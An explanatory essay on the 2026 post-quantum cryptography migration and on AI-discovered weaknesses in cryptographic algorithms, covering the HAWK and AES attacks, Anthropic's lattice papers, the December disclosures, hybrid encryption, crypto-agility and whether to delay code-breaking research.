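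Researchers are now attacking SHA-256, the most widely used member of the SHA-2 family, in the same way. It scrambles its input in 64 steps, and researchers test their attacks on versions with fewer. The best published attack reached 24 steps in 2008, and *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (2026) describes one on 39. Nobody knows whether extending the attack to all 64 steps will take decades or just one good idea, but defenders who read the literature know which algorithm to watch.

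A sudden discovery would remove this warning. Suppose someone had found a way to produce chosen-prefix collisions for SHA-1 with little computation in February 2014. The replacement was 13 years old, and 98 percent of secure websites had not adopted it. Certificate authorities could have stopped signing with SHA-1 within days, as VeriSign did with MD5. But they could not have known whether a forger had already obtained a certificate, and browser makers would have had to choose between trusting possible forgeries and rejecting nearly every secure site.

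## The post-quantum migration and the weaknesses AI found in 2026

In 2026 AI made a sudden discovery of this kind, but it concerned cryptography that the world had already begun to replace for another reason. By December most of the web encryption that Cloudflare measures used the replacement. Website certificates still used the old kind, so an attack on signatures would have come at about the stage the migration from SHA-1 had reached in early 2014.

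### From NIST's call to the deadlines of 2030

NIST called for post-quantum algorithms in December 2016. Cryptographers submitted candidates and spent years trying to break one another's designs. The White House describes this as a ten-year standardisation process. NIST published the first standards in August 2024: ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, for signatures.

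The NSA set its own deadline before the standards were ready. In September 2022 it told the owners of national security systems, which carry classified or military information, what they would need to install. It aimed to finish the migration by 2035, according to Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022). That was ambitious given the agency's own estimate, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all of these systems.

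Several deadlines were moved up in 2026, before the public knew of any AI findings. In April, Cloudflare (2026) set a 2029 target for all its products, and Google chose the same year. In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. NIST's final transition plan followed on October 27, with federal milestones of 2030 for key establishment and 2031 for signatures, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the 2024 draft would have deprecated only the smaller keys in 2030, but the final version covers every approved size.

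The next scheduled date is January 1, 2027, when the purchasing rule for national security systems takes effect. The rule applies to new equipment, so it won't change equipment already in service.

### Encryption is well advanced and signatures have barely started

The best public figure for key agreement comes from Cloudflare, which counts connections to its network by people rather than bots. In early December, 73 percent of these connections used post-quantum key agreement, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). The share was just over 65 percent in April and 52 percent about six months before that, so growth seems to have slowed from roughly two points a month to one. At that rate, the remaining 27 percent would take until early 2029, and it could take longer because the last users to change are usually the slowest.

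The figure covers only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. Cloudflare often fetches the page from the website's own server over a separate connection, which may still use the old method. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for payroll systems or factory networks, and there is little reason to expect them to be as far along as browsers that update themselves.

Almost no certificates are post-quantum. All the connections in Cloudflare's 73 percent still rely on old-style certificates to prove the website's identity. In *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Hale, 2026), Shachar Hirshberg of the company Artemis says that 95 percent of the certificates Artemis sees across its customers use RSA with 2048-bit keys and that none are post-quantum. One company's customers are not a representative sample, but no public website has a post-quantum certificate yet either. Cloudflare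 plans to issue the first ones early in 2027.

This also limits how well the 73 percent are protected. An attacker who can forge the website's signature while the two computers are connecting can sit between the browser and the website, agree on a secure post-quantum key with each, and read everything they send each other.

Engineers had reasons to migrate encryption before signatures. Cloudflare called the move to post-quantum signatures less urgent because a forger would need a working quantum computer, and none is known to exist. That reasoning holds for a quantum computer, which takes years to build and would probably attract attention, but it is much weaker for a mathematical shortcut that runs on ordinary computers. Such a shortcut could let attackers start forging signatures and reading encrypted traffic on the same day. In December 2026, the migration is about three-quarters of the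 way through for a browser user's encryption and roughly at its start for the certificates on the same connection.

The other reason was the size of the signatures. An ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a signature on a common elliptic curve, and a browser receives several signatures each time it connects. Cloudflare's certificates will use a design called Merkle Tree Certificates to avoid most of this extra data. The certificate authority puts many certificate records in a log, hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until a single digest remains, and signs only that digest. A browser that already has the signed digest needs only enough intermediate hashes to check that a website's record is in the log. For a log of a million records, that is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

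GeekRadar reports that Cloudflare has completed a pilot with Chrome but still needs approval before Chrome will trust its certificates. Zorz (2026) reports in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* that Cloudflare has applied to four of the programmes that decide which root keys software trusts.

### The disclosures of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses separately in the months before December, but have not published exact dates. Their joint statement does not make clear whether they found the same weaknesses. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises press reports that the NSA had also been using AI for months to examine cryptographic standards, and that it keeps its results secret.

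On December 2 the NSA told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) and the White House cyber office disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They assessed that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it (NSA, 2026).

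Eight companies backed the government that evening. OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, which Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle also signed, supports moving to NIST's standards as soon as possible. It is two sentences long and contains no dates. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, went further, writing that the company had been briefed on something important and that people should assume the problem extended to anything using RSA or elliptic curves (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). He later softened this to advice to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*).

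Late on December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, pointed out that NIST was apparently referring to the lattice research Anthropic had published on November 30, which is separate from the private findings. NIST's statement therefore left open whether those findings affected the new standards. NIST also promised a more aggressive timetable for retiring the old algorithms, less than six weeks after publishing its previous timetable.

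On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the algorithms, and neither has the government. The next day, Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that outsiders still could not tell whether the findings weaken some mathematical assumptions or defeat them completely.

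### What outsiders can infer

The findings almost certainly concern public-key cryptography. The post-quantum standards replace only public-key algorithms, so advice to adopt them would not help against a weakness in a symmetric cipher such as AES.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, went further and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves can be attacked without a quantum computer. Most of the web uses these curves for key agreement. The NSA asks operators to look for them, but still allows a larger curve, P-384, and RSA with keys of at least 3072 bits. On SMBlog, Bellovin interprets the NSA's list the same way and takes the agency's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring large numbers.

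Hurst reasonably objects that the NSA's guidance of May 2025 already specified P-384 and RSA with 3072 bits, so the new list would probably look the same if nobody had found anything. The remaining evidence comes from anonymous sources. Soghoian reports that Bruce Schneier heard from someone reliable that P-256, one of the suspect curves, was "broken", though cryptographers also use that word for attacks that are far from practical. Cornelißen reports that two sources told the *Financial Times* that RSA with 2048-bit keys is not broken. All of this fits Valsorda's guess, but the sources may not be independent of one another.

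Better evidence that the discovery is real comes from Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He told the *Financial Times* that it was new and sound, and that he saw no immediate danger. British officials could have stayed silent, so their confirmation lends support to the American statements. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions from that week, from Whitehouse's calm assessment to Prince's alarm.

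The December dates are when two friendly companies disclosed that they had found weaknesses, and the public doesn't know when, or whether, a dangerous capability arrived. An intelligence agency may have found the same weaknesses years ago. Soghoian raises this possibility about the NSA, without evidence, and notes that only people with access to classified information could settle it. It is also possible that nobody can yet turn the findings into a usable attack. For now, the events are a test of how owners respond to a warning in the middle of a migration, and the harm from an actual attack remains unknown.

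### Who changed plans, and who has installed anything

| Owner | Completion date before December 2 | Completion date by December 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Several years away | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
| Cloudflare | 2029 | End of 2027 |
| Google | 2029 | No new date in the joint statement |
| US federal agencies | 2030 for key establishment, 2031 for signatures | Unchanged, with a stricter NIST timetable promised |
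| UK organisations with critical systems | January 1, 2031, for the most important work | Unchanged |

The owners who moved furthest had seen the findings or received a briefing. That suggests the private information was more alarming than what was made public, but these companies also have large engineering teams and control most of their own systems. A hospital given the same briefing could not have promised to finish by June.

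Cloudflare (2026) cited AI-accelerated research as the reason for its new date. If an attack on signatures arrived at the start of 2027 and the company migrated at an even pace from then on, its exposure would be 1.5 units if it finished at the end of 2029 and 0.5 if it finished at the end of 2027. The reduction is large, but it covers only Cloudflare's own products and infrastructure.

Most of the gain also comes at the end of the schedule. According to heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029*, the old plan would have brought post-quantum authentication to visitors' connections in mid-2027 and to corporate networks in early 2028. Under the new plan, Cloudflare wants to be able to issue certificates by the end of March 2027 and to support post-quantum logins and connections on its internal and customer interfaces by the end of June. The March date is hardly new, since Zorz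 reported in September that the first certificates were due early in 2027. The main change is that Cloudflare now works on encryption and authentication in parallel and will require its critical suppliers to protect its data with post-quantum cryptography. That requirement could lead companies to migrate sooner than they otherwise would have.

All of these are announcements. The clearest example of shipped software that week came from Tailscale, which makes software that links a company's devices into a private network. Its version 1.106 adds an ML-KEM key exchange to the existing one, so an attacker who recorded the traffic would have to break both. Cornelißen notes that the connection falls back to the old method unless both devices run the new version. Tailscale had probably been working on the release for some time, so it is weak evidence about the warning's effect.

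No party to the joint statements has set a date for browsers to reject the old certificates. Such a date got website owners to stop using SHA-1 after years of advice had failed. Browser makers cannot sensibly set one yet, because websites have no accepted post-quantum certificates to switch to. Once websites have them, a firm rejection date may matter more than any of the December promises.

### If the findings had come before 2016

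Defenders' options in 2015 would have depended heavily on which algorithms the findings affected. If the findings affect only 256-bit curves, owners could have moved to P-384 or to RSA with longer keys. Many products already supported both in 2015, so they could have served as a stopgap, as triple DES did. Some owners would have had little to change in their own systems because they had ignored the NSA's 2005 advice to leave RSA for elliptic curves. But attackers could still have impersonated their sites as long as visitors' browsers accepted forged elliptic-curve certificates.

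An attack on both RSA and elliptic curves would have been far worse, since no standardised replacement existed. A bank and its branches could have shared symmetric keys in advance, as a mobile network does with the SIM cards it issues, but a shopper visiting an online store for the first time would have had no key in common with it. Researchers had designs based on other mathematics, some of them from the 1970s. Engineers would have had to choose among these in a hurry, and cryptographers later broke several of the candidates that NIST considered.

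The toy case gives a rough estimate of the difference. If August 2024 is year 0 of a ten-year migration, an attack in December 2026 arrives in year 2.3. If owners then double their pace, exposure is about 1.5 units. Suppose instead that the attack had come in 2015, an emergency effort had produced standards in three years instead of nine, and owners had then migrated in five years instead of ten. The three years without a replacement would add 3 units and the migration 2.5, for a total of 5.5, almost four times as much.

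The internet carried less business in 2015, but the result would reverse only if a year of attacks then would have done about a quarter of the harm it would do now, or less. The later date has a smaller advantage for signatures alone. Their migration is effectively in year 0, so an attack today would cause 2.5 units even at the doubled pace, a little under half of the 5.5.

Defenders were partly lucky that the algorithms NIST chose to counter the quantum threat can also replace those affected by the AI findings. The new algorithms use different mathematics, and the AI findings happen to affect the old mathematics. If NIST had responded to the quantum threat with enormous RSA keys, owners might have spent ten years installing more RSA, which they would now need to remove. If AI had found a serious weakness in AES, the post-quantum standards would have offered no substitute for it. Some of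 the preparation would still have been useful, because an owner who has listed every place a system uses cryptography can use the list to replace any algorithm.

### The NSA's six steps

The first of the NSA's six steps, as Hale sets them out, is to list where an organisation uses cryptography, including the signatures that devices check before they accept new firmware. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security suggests also listing algorithms the organisation used in the past, since thieves may still hold encrypted data from an old breach. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that any federal agency starting its inventory now has already ignored an executive order and a White House directive.

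The next step is to move web services and similar connections to TLS 1.3 with approved settings. Post-quantum key agreement is defined only for that version, so a server on TLS 1.2 cannot simply switch it on. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also wants operators to find and remove several methods that the government has not approved, some of which are widely used to secure websites. Removing them prevents downgrade attacks such as FREAK and Logjam.

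Third, organisations set up post-quantum certification authorities and root keys. Fourth, they use these to replace their certificates and software-signing keys. R Street Institute points out that these two steps must happen in this order, because an authority has to exist before it can issue anything. Hurst's warning about leaving old roots in place also applies here.

The fifth step is to update software and firmware so that devices can use the new algorithms. A device normally checks an update with the key it already has, so the owner has to deliver the new key in an update signed with the old algorithm. If attackers learn to forge such signatures first, they can send the device their own update, and the owner may have to visit every machine.

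The last step deals with equipment that nobody can upgrade. Owners sort it by importance, plan to replace what they must, and monitor their networks for weak cryptography still in use. Laptops, routers and badge readers may have cryptography that was permanently set at the factory, as Keenan Skelly of Divergent Labs told Hale, and replacing them takes money that most organisations have not budgeted. Monitoring can show which devices still accept old signatures, but it is much less likely to reveal an attack, because a forged signature passes the same mathematical check as a genuine one.

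The R Street Institute expects the whole list to take months to years, and takes "immediately" to mean that organisations should start now. It fears that those that try to finish immediately will cause outages. Soghoian worries about an upgrade as large as the one for the year-2000 bug, but without the years of planning and testing. Federal buyers also face a shortage, because as of September only 16 post-quantum implementations had the certification needed for government purchases.

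The purchasing rule therefore matters more than its modest scope suggests. If a type of equipment lasts 15 years and owners replace it at an even rate, each further year of buying the old kind fills about 7 percent of the stock with new equipment that cannot be fixed. A device that an agency buys on the last day of 2026 would last until the end of 2041, eleven years after the federal deadline for key establishment. The NSA also wants buyers to ask for enough spare memory and processing power to run future algorithms, so that owners of equipment bought in 2027 will not have to replace it when someone finds another weakness.

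## When the attack falls on the replacement

Finishing the post-quantum migration protects owners only if the new algorithms are secure. An attack on the old system does less harm the later it comes, because fewer owners still rely on it. The reverse is true of an attack on the replacement, which does the least harm before anyone has adopted it and more with each owner who does.

Suppose someone breaks the new algorithm during the toy case's ten-year migration. Owners who have installed it must replace it, at the original pace of a tenth of the system per year. If the attack arrives in year 5, half of the system is exposed and needs five years to move, for a total exposure of 1.25 units. If it arrives in year 10, the whole system is exposed and the total is 5 units. These figures assume that another standard is ready. If cryptographers need three years to choose one, everyone who had migrated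 stays exposed for those years too.

| Arrival of the attack on the new algorithm | Installations to repeat | Exposure with a spare standard ready | Exposure if choosing again takes three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the standard | None | 0 | 0 |
| Year 5 | Half | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Year 10 | All | 5 | 8 |

Choosing a different replacement before the standard is set keeps owners on the old system while they wait. If this delays the migration by a year, and an attack on the old system arrives in year 5, exposure to that attack rises from 1.25 to 1.8 units. A standards body can avoid most of the delay by evaluating several candidates at once, as NIST did.

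### Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow was one of three finalists for signatures in NIST's selection. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. His attack recovered a secret key at the smallest proposed size in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. NIST left Rainbow out of the choices it announced that July.

NIST did not select SIKE, a key agreement method, in July 2022 but kept it for a fourth round as a possible addition. By the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had an attack that Anthropic says took an hour on a laptop. The attack exploited the extra curve points that SIKE required each side to send. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), nobody has shown that the general problem behind SIKE is easy. SQIsign, a signature scheme from the same branch of mathematics, is still a candidate.

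Neither algorithm was a standard, so hardly any owner had anything to replace. Designers and reviewers lost years of work to the breaks, and NIST was left with less variety. Two of the three signature schemes it chose in 2022 are based on lattices, and it called for further candidates the same year.

The break would have been much worse if it had come after SIKE was adopted. People who had switched from elliptic curves to SIKE alone would have been less safe than people who had done nothing, because a laptop could break SIKE but not elliptic curves. Switching again would not have protected traffic that eavesdroppers had already recorded.

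### HAWK and a partial attack on AES

HAWK was one of the candidates submitted in response to NIST's new call. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST advanced nine of them to a third round (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*). HAWK was the only one of the nine based on lattices.

A lattice is a regular grid of points. On squared paper, two arrows, one step right and one step up, can reach every point. The arrows (5, 3) and (3, 2) also reach every point, but only by long detours. Going from the short pair to a long pair is easy. Going back takes a minute on squared paper, but nobody knows a fast way to do it in hundreds of dimensions. *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that HAWK's secret key is a tidy description of a grid and its public key is a scrambled description of the same grid. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use a related problem, in which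 the attacker must find the grid point closest to a given position.

Many of these schemes use structured lattices, whose coordinates follow a pattern in which a few numbers determine the rest. This makes the keys small and the calculations fast, but an attacker may be able to exploit the pattern. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved in *HAWK* that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could halve its bits of security. Nobody knew of such a symmetry until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found one. Anthropic published the attack on July 28, 2026.

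The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The person supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. One copy of the model rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, and a second copy found a way to make it work. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* reports that the attack recovered working keys for a deliberately weak version of HAWK in a few hours on one server. For the smaller of the two sizes meant for real use, the attack cut the estimated number of operations from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸, which is still too many to carry out.

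Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, identify other lattice structures that would avoid the attack. Doubling the key size would also restore the lost security, but small keys were the main reason to want HAWK.

HAWK was still a candidate, so it belongs in the first row of the table. If half the world's websites had already adopted it, their owners would have had to start the migration again, although the attack would not have let anyone forge their certificates immediately. NIST had suspected the weak spot. *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a May discussion among cryptographers, quotes NIST's view that HAWK rested on "relatively novel security assumptions".

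Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June. Within weeks, others had found a weaker attack by a different route, described in a preprint dated July 17. Hengyi Luo later said GPT-5.6 had produced that attack with little human guidance.

Anthropic's other July result was an attack on AES, which is already used almost everywhere, so a real break would belong in the last row of the table. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in ten rounds, and the attack works on a version with seven. Earlier attacks prepared a large lookup table, then guessed nine bytes of key material to use it. The model found a fingerprint that does not depend on one of those bytes, so the attacker has one fewer to guess.

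Anthropic describes the attack as 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but the attacker must still get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* calculates that the improvement is only 2.7 bits when time and data are balanced. Two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that this attack was correct, whereas anyone can run the attack on HAWK and see whether it recovers a key.

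### The lattice papers of November 30

ML-KEM and ML-DSA also use structured lattices. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind them. An unreleased model had found the results. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time.

That term describes how the work grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps. Going from *n* = 1,024 to 2,048 raises the work from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps. If it takes *n* to the power of log₂ *n* steps instead, the same change raises the work only from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹. The second method always takes fewer steps once the problem is large enough. But the exponent in Anthropic's algorithm is far larger than in this example, so that point lies well beyond the size of any key in use.

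The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, assessed the papers after Anthropic shared drafts with several of its members on November 16. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The best previously known attacks need vastly less computation, but are still far beyond practical reach.

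The new algorithm's speed-up also appears only as the structured blocks that make up the lattice get larger. ML-KEM and ML-DSA combine several blocks of size 256, and their stronger versions use more blocks rather than larger ones. FN-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST is also standardising, uses blocks of 512 or 1,024, but Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, considers these much too small for the attack as well.

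Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient. CIRG mentions in a footnote that separate recent work lets ordinary computers attack structured lattices slightly faster. That work builds on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain problems are.

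### What the papers mean for ML-KEM and ML-DSA

None of these cryptographers thinks the attack threatens either standard today, but they differ over how much it has changed the standards' future. Steven Galbraith of the University of Auckland called the result "over-hyped" and said it had no impact on the proposed systems, according to News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) agrees that an attack on deployed systems would need astronomical resources and welcomes the research as a stress test. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company whose encryption products belong to a field that relies heavily on lattices.

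Anthropic is more concerned about its own result. According to News Wire, the company has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and considers the papers a limited sign that someone may find weaknesses later. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) notes that the company still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but leaves open whether the improvements will matter at real key sizes.

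Ryan and CIRG also give different practical advice. Ryan tells owners who already use the new algorithms to do nothing for now, because rushing to change keys could introduce mistakes more dangerous than the attack. CIRG wants owners to choose the highest security level each application can support. It also wants standards bodies to approve more algorithms built on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. Both positions are reasonable, since Ryan is mainly concerned with systems already running and CIRG with systems not yet built.

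An owner who reacted to every announcement would also have reacted to false ones. In August 2026 Daniel Simon claimed to have found a quantum algorithm that solved lattice problems much faster than Anthropic's. By August 15 three other researchers had proved that the algorithm could not work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

If somebody does break structured lattices, the damage to web connections will differ between key agreement and signatures. About three-quarters of browser connections to Cloudflare already use post-quantum key agreement, so a break of ML-KEM would come late in that migration. Websites have barely begun to use ML-DSA in their certificates, so a break of it would mostly change plans. That slow start also leaves the certificates most exposed to an attack on the old signatures.

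Better AI cryptanalysis could break either the old algorithm or its replacement. Green (2026) argues in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that the world could hardly have chosen a better time for such a capability, because so many new algorithms are still under evaluation. The toy case partly supports this. If an attack is equally likely to hit the old algorithm or the new one, and a spare is ready, expected exposure is 2.5 units at either end of the migration and 1.25 in the middle. If choosing a new algorithm takes three years, expected exposure is lowest earlier, about three and a half years in. An attack that broke both algorithms would be equally bad at any stage, since everyone would have to move. Green makes a similar exception for AI that undermines all the hard problems cryptographers use.

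### Hybrid encryption

Owners can protect against a bad replacement by using it together with the old algorithm. In September 2024, Google announced that Chrome would combine ML-KEM with X25519, a key agreement based on an elliptic curve. The browser and the server run both methods and mix the two results into one key. An attacker who has only one of the results learns nothing useful about the key. If each method has a 10 percent chance of failing while the data still matters, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 percent.

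SIKE shows the value of combining a replacement with the algorithm it is meant to replace. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real browser connections, always combined with X25519. An eavesdropper who recorded those connections can now break the SIKE half on a laptop but still has to break X25519.

Hybrid key agreement adds a negligible amount of data. X25519 adds 32 bytes in each direction, while ML-KEM at the size Chrome uses already sends more than a thousand. The main burden is complexity, because engineers have to maintain and test two methods and agree on how to combine them. Once the older method no longer adds security, owners also face a second, smaller migration to remove it. Hybrid signatures are more awkward, because certificates and the software that checks them must handle two keys. They also provide no protection if the verifier accepts either signature alone.

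Chrome's combination would not help against the lattice attack of November 30. That attack needs an enormous quantum computer, and a far smaller one would already have broken X25519, the elliptic-curve half. X25519 protects against a break of ML-KEM on ordinary computers, and even that protection is in doubt if the unpublished findings of December affect elliptic curves of this size. To guard against a quantum attack on lattices, an owner would have to combine ML-KEM with a post-quantum algorithm that uses different mathematics, as CIRG suggests. The same AI models can also work on breaking both halves, so their failures may be related in a way the 1 percent figure does not account for.

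Anthropic and CIRG both recommend hybrids. Membrey (2026) does too in *AI and encryption*, arguing that businesses should switch now without trusting the new encryption alone. Membrey works for ExpressVPN, which builds post-quantum encryption into its product. The German and French cybersecurity agencies have favoured hybrids for years. Daniel Bernstein, one of the cryptographers who attacked RC4 in 2013, campaigned in 2025 against letting web connections use ML-KEM alone.

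The NSA has been the most prominent sceptic of hybrids. In its guidance for national security systems, it expresses confidence in the new algorithms alone, does not require hybrids, and warns that they add complexity and a second migration. Its case is weakest for key agreement in browsers, where the hybrid already works and adds almost no overhead. The case is stronger for signatures, because their migration has barely begun and breaking them cannot expose old messages.

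### Crypto-agility

Crypto-agility is the ability to replace an algorithm quickly, without redesigning the system around it. In practice, applications call a generic signing function in a shared library instead of specifying ML-DSA, and a central setting controls which algorithm the library uses. Agility also depends on the inventory and the spare memory that the NSA recommends.

Suppose agility lets owners move the whole system in two years instead of ten. An attack on the replacement in year 10 then causes 1 unit of harm instead of 5. If no spare standard exists and choosing one takes three years, the harm is 4 units instead of 8, and 3 of those 4 come from waiting. Agility therefore prevents a larger share of the harm when a spare standard is ready.

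Otto reports that NIST picked HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for key agreement. For signatures, NIST's existing standard SLH-DSA is an alternative that relies only on hash functions, but its signatures take at least 7,856 bytes, more than three times the size of the smallest ML-DSA signatures.

Agility cannot protect messages that an eavesdropper recorded before the switch, but a hybrid can if its other algorithm remains unbroken. An agile system can also be easier to attack if it keeps accepting old algorithms, as the downgrade attacks FREAK and Logjam showed.

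I have found no one in this debate who opposes agility in principle, but few organisations have it.

 

*AI Broke a NIST Candidate* estimates that most owners would need years to change a cryptographic setting everywhere, and that some hardware could never change. It recommends building cryptographic agility, the ability to make such changes easily, during the current migration, while owners have a budget and a reason to work on every certificate and device. Owners who leave it until later will have to do much of the same work twice.

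### If there is no safe replacement

Both remedies assume that some public-key algorithm is safe. Govind Pimpale questions this in AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026). A symmetric cipher only has to scramble its input thoroughly, and there are countless ways to do that. Public-key encryption needs an operation with enough structure for two strangers to arrive at the same secret, and mathematicians know only a few such operations. Pimpale suggests that any structure that lets the strangers do this may also let an eavesdropper find the secret.

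In 1995, the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, and nobody has proved which one is ours. In one, "Cryptomania", public-key encryption is possible. In another, "Minicrypt", some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but strangers cannot agree on a secret in public.

Pimpale gives several reasons why AI might find out. A model can easily check whether an attack recovers the key, so the training methods that worked for mathematics and programming should suit cryptanalysis too. Developers can also train models on weakened ciphers and gradually strengthen the ciphers. And human scrutiny has been thin, with perhaps a few hundred researchers working on any one branch of post-quantum cryptography.

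Public-key encryption could also become unusable without a general result that breaks all of it. If new algorithms take 10 to 20 years to install and attacks on individual algorithms come more often than that, system owners would always be relying on something broken. In August 2026, researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack on McEliece, the oldest post-quantum scheme, which had survived for nearly 50 years. Preliminary estimates put the computation needed for the attack below NIST's security threshold.

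In Minicrypt, symmetric ciphers, hash functions and signatures would still work, so phones could check their updates and browsers could check a website's identity. But two people who had never met could not set up a private conversation using only their usernames. They would have to exchange a key in person, perhaps by scanning a code on each other's phones.

Pimpale expects the web to rely on a trusted intermediary. Each customer would receive a secret key on a physical card, like a SIM card, and the intermediary would hold a copy. When a customer visited a shop's website, the intermediary would send both sides a new session key, encrypted under the key it shared with each. The intermediary could read everything they sent, and a government could order it to. Pimpale therefore proposes splitting the role among, say, five providers in different countries, so that any three could construct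 a session key together but one alone could not. Building this system before anyone needs it would leave time to design such protections.

The evidence supports the first step of this argument better than the last. AI halved HAWK's bits of security but gained less than three bits against a shortened AES, which fits the claim, shared by Green, that public-key algorithms are more fragile. But the attacks on SIKE and HAWK each exploited a feature of one design, and neither suggests a method that would work against all public-key algorithms. Anthropic's November papers even strengthened the case for one family, unstructured lattices.

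Failed attacks would be the best evidence that some public-key algorithms are safe, but researchers seldom publish them. CIRG has asked the AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each.

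## Delay the capability or hasten the migration?

CIRG's cryptographers want AI companies to say more about their code-breaking research, including failed attempts. The NSA has reportedly asked the same companies to pause this research. Publishing it would help owners judge which algorithms to trust, while pausing it might give them more time to migrate.

### Differential technology development

According to Sandberg, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced differential technological development to explore how the risks of advanced AI depend on which other technologies arrive before it. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into advice for governments, research funders and companies in *Differential technology development* (2022). They suggest delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk and preferring those that reduce it. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation*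 (2024), gives the same advice under a new name. The strategy works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

They divide protective technologies into three types. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself. Sandberg's example is the permissive action link, a lock that began to reduce the risk of nuclear weapons being misused in the 1960s. A defensive technology reduces the damage without changing the dangerous technology, as a vaccine does for a virus. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for coal.

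Safeguards that stop a commercial AI model from helping to break a cipher are a safety technology. Post-quantum cryptography is a defensive technology against quantum computers, and Sandberg calls it a clear example of the strategy. For a website owner, it is also a substitute for RSA.

Nuclear locks existed for years before the migration to them was complete, and they did little for weapons that didn't have them yet. Sandberg notes that the military resented the locks and took many years to adopt them, although they were mandatory. Someone may even have deliberately set the codes to a string of zeros.

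Sandberg also argues that protective technologies have an advantage because they don't need everyone's agreement. If ten laboratories each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish a dangerous result, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will. This is called the unilateralist's curse. The same effect helps a useful defence, since only one funder has to recognise its value. But the advantage applies only to inventing a defence, not installing it. NIST could standardise ML-KEM by itself, but every system owner has to adopt it, and a forger may need only one old root key that nobody removed.

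### The argument for delay

The case for delaying a code-breaking capability during a migration has five premises:

1. An attack does less harm when more of the system has migrated.
2. Someone can postpone the attack's arrival.
3. Owners will not put off their own work by as long as the delay lasts.
4. A sound migration does not need the research that the delay would stop.
5. No rival gets the capability first.

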